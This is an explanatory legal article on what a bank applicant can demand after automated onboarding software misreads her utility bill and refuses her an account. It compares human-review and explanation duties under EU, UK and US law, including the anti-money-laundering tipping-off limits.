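A bank still has a duty to explain a decision when a person reviews the software's output, because the paragraph applies to all decisions "resulting from automated processes", not only those that software makes alone. The bank also can't easily argue that someone it turned away never became a customer. The same paragraph refers to refusing a business relationship "with a customer", so the word has to include people the bank refused.

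The Regulation doesn't define meaningful human intervention, and Article 76 doesn't require the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) to do so. But the stated purpose, accuracy, is a useful guide. A reviewer who sees the software's verdict but not the bill can't ensure that the date is accurate.

On this reading, a bank that only sampled rejections or sent only low-confidence cases to staff would not meet the requirement, because many refusals would take effect without human intervention. Banks may argue that an appeal is enough, since a decision is "subject to" intervention if a person will look at it on request. The structure of the paragraph weakens this argument, because it gives the customer a separate right to challenge the decision, and requiring intervention would add little if it began only after a challenge. No court has settled the question, and none is likely to before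 the rule applies.

### Does the law force the bank to refuse her?

Under Article 21 of the Regulation, a bank must not take on a customer if it can't complete its due diligence. A compliance officer could cite this rule to defend the refusal, but the bank was able to check this applicant's address because it had a recent bill on file, which it misread.

The three-month limit also appears to be the bank's own choice. Article 22 of the Regulation requires the bank to obtain the applicant's usual place of residence, along with her names, nationalities and place and date of birth. The bank may verify her identity with an identity document and, "where relevant", information from reliable and independent sources. The article contains no reference to utility bills or their age. A bank may also rely on electronic identification that meets EU standards, which would avoid the need to read a photograph.

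Under Article 23, a bank may even open the account before it finishes its checks, provided that safeguards prevent any transactions until then. The applicant would have an account number to give her employer while somebody looked at the bill. This makes a short delay less damaging than a refusal, though it doesn't help much if her wages arrive before the bank has finished.

The Regulation also requires banks to keep records of refusals, including the supporting documents and the justification. A bank that discovers a systematic error should therefore be able to identify the other people it turned away for the same reason. The bank must strengthen its procedures when it finds weaknesses, but the Regulation does not expressly require it to contact those people.

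### When a score counts as the decision

Until July 2027, the main protection in the EU is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (quoted in Centre for Information Policy Leadership, 2024). *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a guide by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, describes this as a prohibition in principle, so it protects applicants even if they do not object.

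The prohibition has three exceptions. A firm may let a machine decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A bank would probably argue that automated checks are necessary for opening an account. It might struggle to show that refusing people without human involvement is also necessary, particularly if it already employs reviewers.

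Article 22 would cover both a trained forgery detector and a fixed rule that rejects any bill more than three months old, because it isn't limited to AI. A bank could still argue that refusing an account doesn't affect the applicant significantly enough for the article to apply. The leading case on explanations arose from a mobile phone contract at €10 a month, so an applicant refused a current account has a good argument that the effect is significant enough. Refusal of a savings account may not qualify if the applicant already has several others.

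Firms could also try to avoid the rules by each saying that the other one decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, largely ruled this out in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for someone whom a bank then refused a loan. SCHUFA could argue that it had only supplied a number, and the bank could argue that its employee had made the decision. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on the judgment, describes the difficulty of determining whether the agency had made an automated decision when somebody else gave the final answer. The Court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the firm that receives it relies heavily on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

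The same reasoning could apply to a company that checks documents for banks. If a bank nearly always follows the company's "declined" results, the check may count as the decision, even if a bank employee clicks the final button. This would extend the ruling, though, because SCHUFA's score predicted whether someone would repay debts, and the Court hasn't decided whether the same rule covers document checks.

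A contract between the bank and the supplier wouldn't necessarily change this. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns credit agencies that clauses about who decides may not protect them if the lender's decision always follows the score. It considers whether agencies could add their own reviewers, for all decisions or a meaningful sample, but doubts that their business would remain viable. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, the bank employee's intervention must involve real reflection and deliberation, and a pretence of review doesn't count.

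These tests depend on what the reviewer does, so a regulator would want evidence of it. Records of how long reviewers spend on a file, what they see and which decisions they overturn would help a bank far more than a box marked "reviewed".

Penalties for breaking these rules may be large. Meelo's *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026), a blog post from a vendor in this market, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts without real human intervention. The case concerns drivers' work rather than bank customers, and a vendor's blog is weak evidence for a fine of that size.

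### What the bank has to explain

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10 phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too low. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. Her case, C-203/22, led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's most useful ruling for a wrongly rejected applicant. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, summarises the judgment of 27 February 2025.

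The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't tell from it why the company refused them.

For the applicant with the misread bill, this could mean telling her the date the software recorded and the earliest date it would have accepted, instead of only "We could not verify your profile."

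The explanation must also match what happened. The Austrian customer had received information that apparently didn't fit the assessment behind her refusal, and Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the company must explain such a discrepancy. So a bank that refused someone over the date on a bill couldn't meet its duty by sending a standard paragraph about its risk policy.

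Trade secrets give a company only a limited excuse for not explaining a rejection. If it believes that an explanation would reveal them, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't automatically exclude trade secrets from disclosure. A supplier might persuade a court to keep the details of its forgery detector secret, but it would struggle to justify withholding the date on the applicant's own bill.

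The GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic only for decisions that fall under Article 22. If a reviewer properly considered the file but missed the swapped date, as the machine did, the decision was not solely automated, and the applicant may lose the right to that explanation. She can still request a copy of her personal data, which should include the date the bank recorded, and demand that the bank correct it, but she would have to know that she can ask for this. From July 2027, Article 76(5) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation provides a right to an explanation whether or not a person took part in the decision.

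Regulators already enforce the GDPR's duty to explain. On 30 September 2025, the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after the company automatically rejected credit card applications and failed to explain why. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, applicants who asked for an explanation received boilerplate. The case involved credit, but it is the closest enforcement case to a refused bank account.

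Applicants for a basic payment account have a more direct right to a reason. Under the EU's Payment Accounts Directive (2014/92), which member states have had to apply since September 2016, anyone living legally in the EU can ask for such an account. A bank that refuses must promptly give the specific reason in writing, free of charge, and explain how to complain, unless disclosure would conflict with national security, public policy or money-laundering rules. This applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. By 10 July 2027, AMLA and the European Banking Authority must issue guidelines on how banks can offer these accounts and still meet their anti-money-laundering duties.

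The GDPR may change, but the existing Article 22 still applies. The European Commission proposed changing the article in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise draft in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The Council can't begin negotiations with the European Parliament until the Parliament has a position too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

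### Which onboarding tools does the AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and most onboarding tools for ordinary bank accounts seem to fall outside that category. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score. *Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI. Algorytm sprawdzi Twoje dochody i historię płatności*, an article in the Polish newspaper Dziennik.pl, explains that systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt. Annex III also covers some biometric systems, but not those whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. That exclusion fits tools that compare a selfie with a passport portrait.

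| Tool | Probable position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Reader that extracts the date from a utility bill for a current account | Not on the high-risk list |
| Selfie compared with the applicant's own passport | Excluded, if it only confirms identity |
| Forgery detector | Likely exempt as fraud detection |
| Model that scores an applicant for a loan or an overdraft | High-risk |
| Reader that extracts income from payslips for that model | Depends on how far it influences the credit decision |

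The last row is uncertain because the Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that don't materially influence a decision. A document reader can decide an application if it misreads an income of €3,000 as €300, even though it may look like a clerical tool.

The European Commission tried to clarify such cases in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft, a bank can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that a supplier that markets a general-purpose model for sensitive uses may not be able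 to avoid the high-risk classification simply by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* points out that the exemption for fraud detection doesn't cover systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Such a system stays high-risk even if it can also detect fraud.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring now begin on 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that an amending regulation, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties from August 2026. Where they apply, suppliers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight, and banks must assign people able to provide that oversight. A person harmed by a decision may also be entitled to a clear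 explanation of the system's role. The applicant with the misread bill would probably get none of these protections from the Act, because she applied for a current account and not for credit.

### Britain allows the machine to refuse first

Since 5 February 2026, British law has been more permissive than the EU's. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition towards a framework based on safeguards, and notes that it isn't retroactive.

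A bank may now generally make a significant decision by machine alone, if it gives the applicant information about the decision and lets her make representations, have a person intervene and contest the outcome. The software that misread the bill could therefore lawfully refuse the applicant in seconds, and a person would have to look at the bill only if she asked.

A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time or list what the reviewer must see. Ministers can specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, opened a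 consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

Stricter rules apply if the decision rests even partly on sensitive data, which includes data from a face comparison that identifies someone. A machine may then decide alone only if the customer has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. If only the bill's date caused the refusal, the bank could argue that the looser rules apply. That argument is weaker if the bank combines the selfie, the passport and the bill into one risk score, because the face comparison then contributed to the result.

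The Court of Justice's rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet don't bind British courts, but judges may take them into account. An applicant in London can therefore cite the Dun & Bradstreet ruling when she asks for an explanation, though a judge may not follow it.

She also has some protection under the FCA's Consumer Duty, which has applied to products on sale since 31 July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The Duty contains no specific right to human review, but a bank that knew its software misread a supplier's bills and didn't fix the fault would struggle to defend itself. The FCA can take action against such a bank, though an individual can't sue under the Duty.

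She can also complain to the bank, which generally has eight weeks to respond, and then take the dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service within six months of the bank's final answer. The service accepts complaints from potential customers, so Mr N and Mr O could bring their refusals to it. An ombudsman can order compensation or other steps, and the decision binds the bank if the applicant accepts it. But the ruling covers only one person's complaint, as in Mr N's case.

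Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also had to follow new statutory rules on data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The applicant can complain under these rules about the wrong date in her file, and then go to the ICO. This second complaint is sensible because the ombudsman may find a refusal reasonable even when the data behind it is wrong.

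### American law gives more to borrowers than to depositors

Since October 2003, a federal customer identification rule has required American banks to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and to verify enough to form a reasonable belief that they know who the customer is. A bank's written procedures must cover when it will decline to open an account. The rule doesn't require the bank to explain a refusal to the applicant, offer an appeal or have a person review the decision.

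The best-known duties to explain a rejection come from credit law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must notify her, normally within 30 days, and either give specific reasons or tell her she can request them. These rules don't cover a current account without a credit line, because it isn't credit. If the applicant had sent the same bill with a credit card application, she could have obtained a reason, but the lender could probably have satisfied the rule by writing "unable to verify your address", without telling her that the software had swapped two numbers.

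Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bank that refuses an account wholly or partly because of a consumer report must notify the applicant and name the agency that supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. The Act can cover ordinary bank accounts, because some agencies keep records of people's past accounts, including unpaid overdrafts. But a utility bill that the applicant uploaded isn't a consumer report. A lawyer might argue that the result of an outside company's document check is one, but that would depend on what the company collects and what it tells the bank.

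A rejected customer's rights can therefore depend more on where the error arose than on the harm it caused. She has a right to see and dispute a mistake in an agency's file, but may have neither right if the bank's own software misread her bill. She can complain to the bank, its regulator or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but complaining does not give her a general right to a human decision or to the account.

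### One misread bill under four sets of rules

The table is based on three assumptions: she applied for an ordinary current account, nobody reported her to the authorities, and the refusal is serious enough for data protection law to apply.

| Place and date | Must a person look? | Must she get a reason? | Can she contest it? | Who can order a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, before 10 July 2027 | Yes, at least on request where the bank relies on contract or consent | Yes, on request, if the machine decided alone | Yes, on the same basis | Data protection authority or court |
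| EU, from 10 July 2027 | Yes, as part of the decision | Yes, on request | Yes | The same bodies under the GDPR; anti-money-laundering supervisors can also act against the bank |
| UK, since 5 February 2026 | On request, if the machine decided alone | She must get information about the decision | Yes | Ombudsman, ICO or court |
| US | No general federal duty | Probably not, unless credit or a consumer report was involved | No general federal right | Regulators or courts, if the bank broke a specific rule |

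In the EU and Britain, data protection authorities can order a bank to correct a wrong date or answer a request, and courts can award compensation. It is less clear whether either could make the bank open the account. The new European rule, Article 76(5), gives the customer a right to challenge the decision but does not name a body to hear the challenge, so she would presumably start with the bank.

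### Why can't the bank just tell her?

Banks sometimes have a legal reason to withhold information from a customer. Article 69 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation requires a bank to report to the national financial intelligence unit if it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that money or activities are linked to crime. Article 73 forbids the bank to tell the customer that it has made a report, that it is assessing one, or that an analysis of possible money laundering is under way or may follow. Existing EU rules already prohibit similar disclosures. British law makes such "tipping off" a crime in some circumstances, and American banks may not reveal a suspicious activity report or anything that would show that one exists.

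The ban covers the existence of a report and the analysis behind it, not every failed check. When a bank can't complete its due diligence, Article 21 requires it to consider making a report, but it has to make one only if there is a suspicion. An old electricity bill is a poor reason to suspect anyone of money laundering. With no report to disclose, the bank can tell the applicant which document failed, what date it recorded and what date it needed.

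The case is harder when the software misreads a bill dated 12 October as dated in the future and flags a possible forgery. If an employee then suspects fraud and files a report, the bank must not tell the applicant about the report. The Regulation withholds the right to an explanation and a challenge "in relation to a report", but it isn't clear how much this exception covers when the same misreading caused both the refusal and the report. If a bank interprets it broadly and gives no reason, the applicant can't point out that the date is wrong, and a false suspicion stays on record with the authorities. She would also have trouble getting compensation for the report, because Article 72 protects banks from liability for reports they make in good faith, even if no crime took place.

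Complete silence can also defeat the purpose of the ban. If a bank explains every refusal except those it has reported, a real money launderer can infer from the missing explanation that the bank is suspicious. Routinely explaining document failures avoids that signal, so long as the explanation is true and reveals nothing about a report. The bank could store the document result separately from any record of suspicion, and show only the document result to the staff who answer applicants. An employee could then tell an applicant over the phone that the system read the bill's date as 11 March 2026, and the applicant could reply that it says 3 November.
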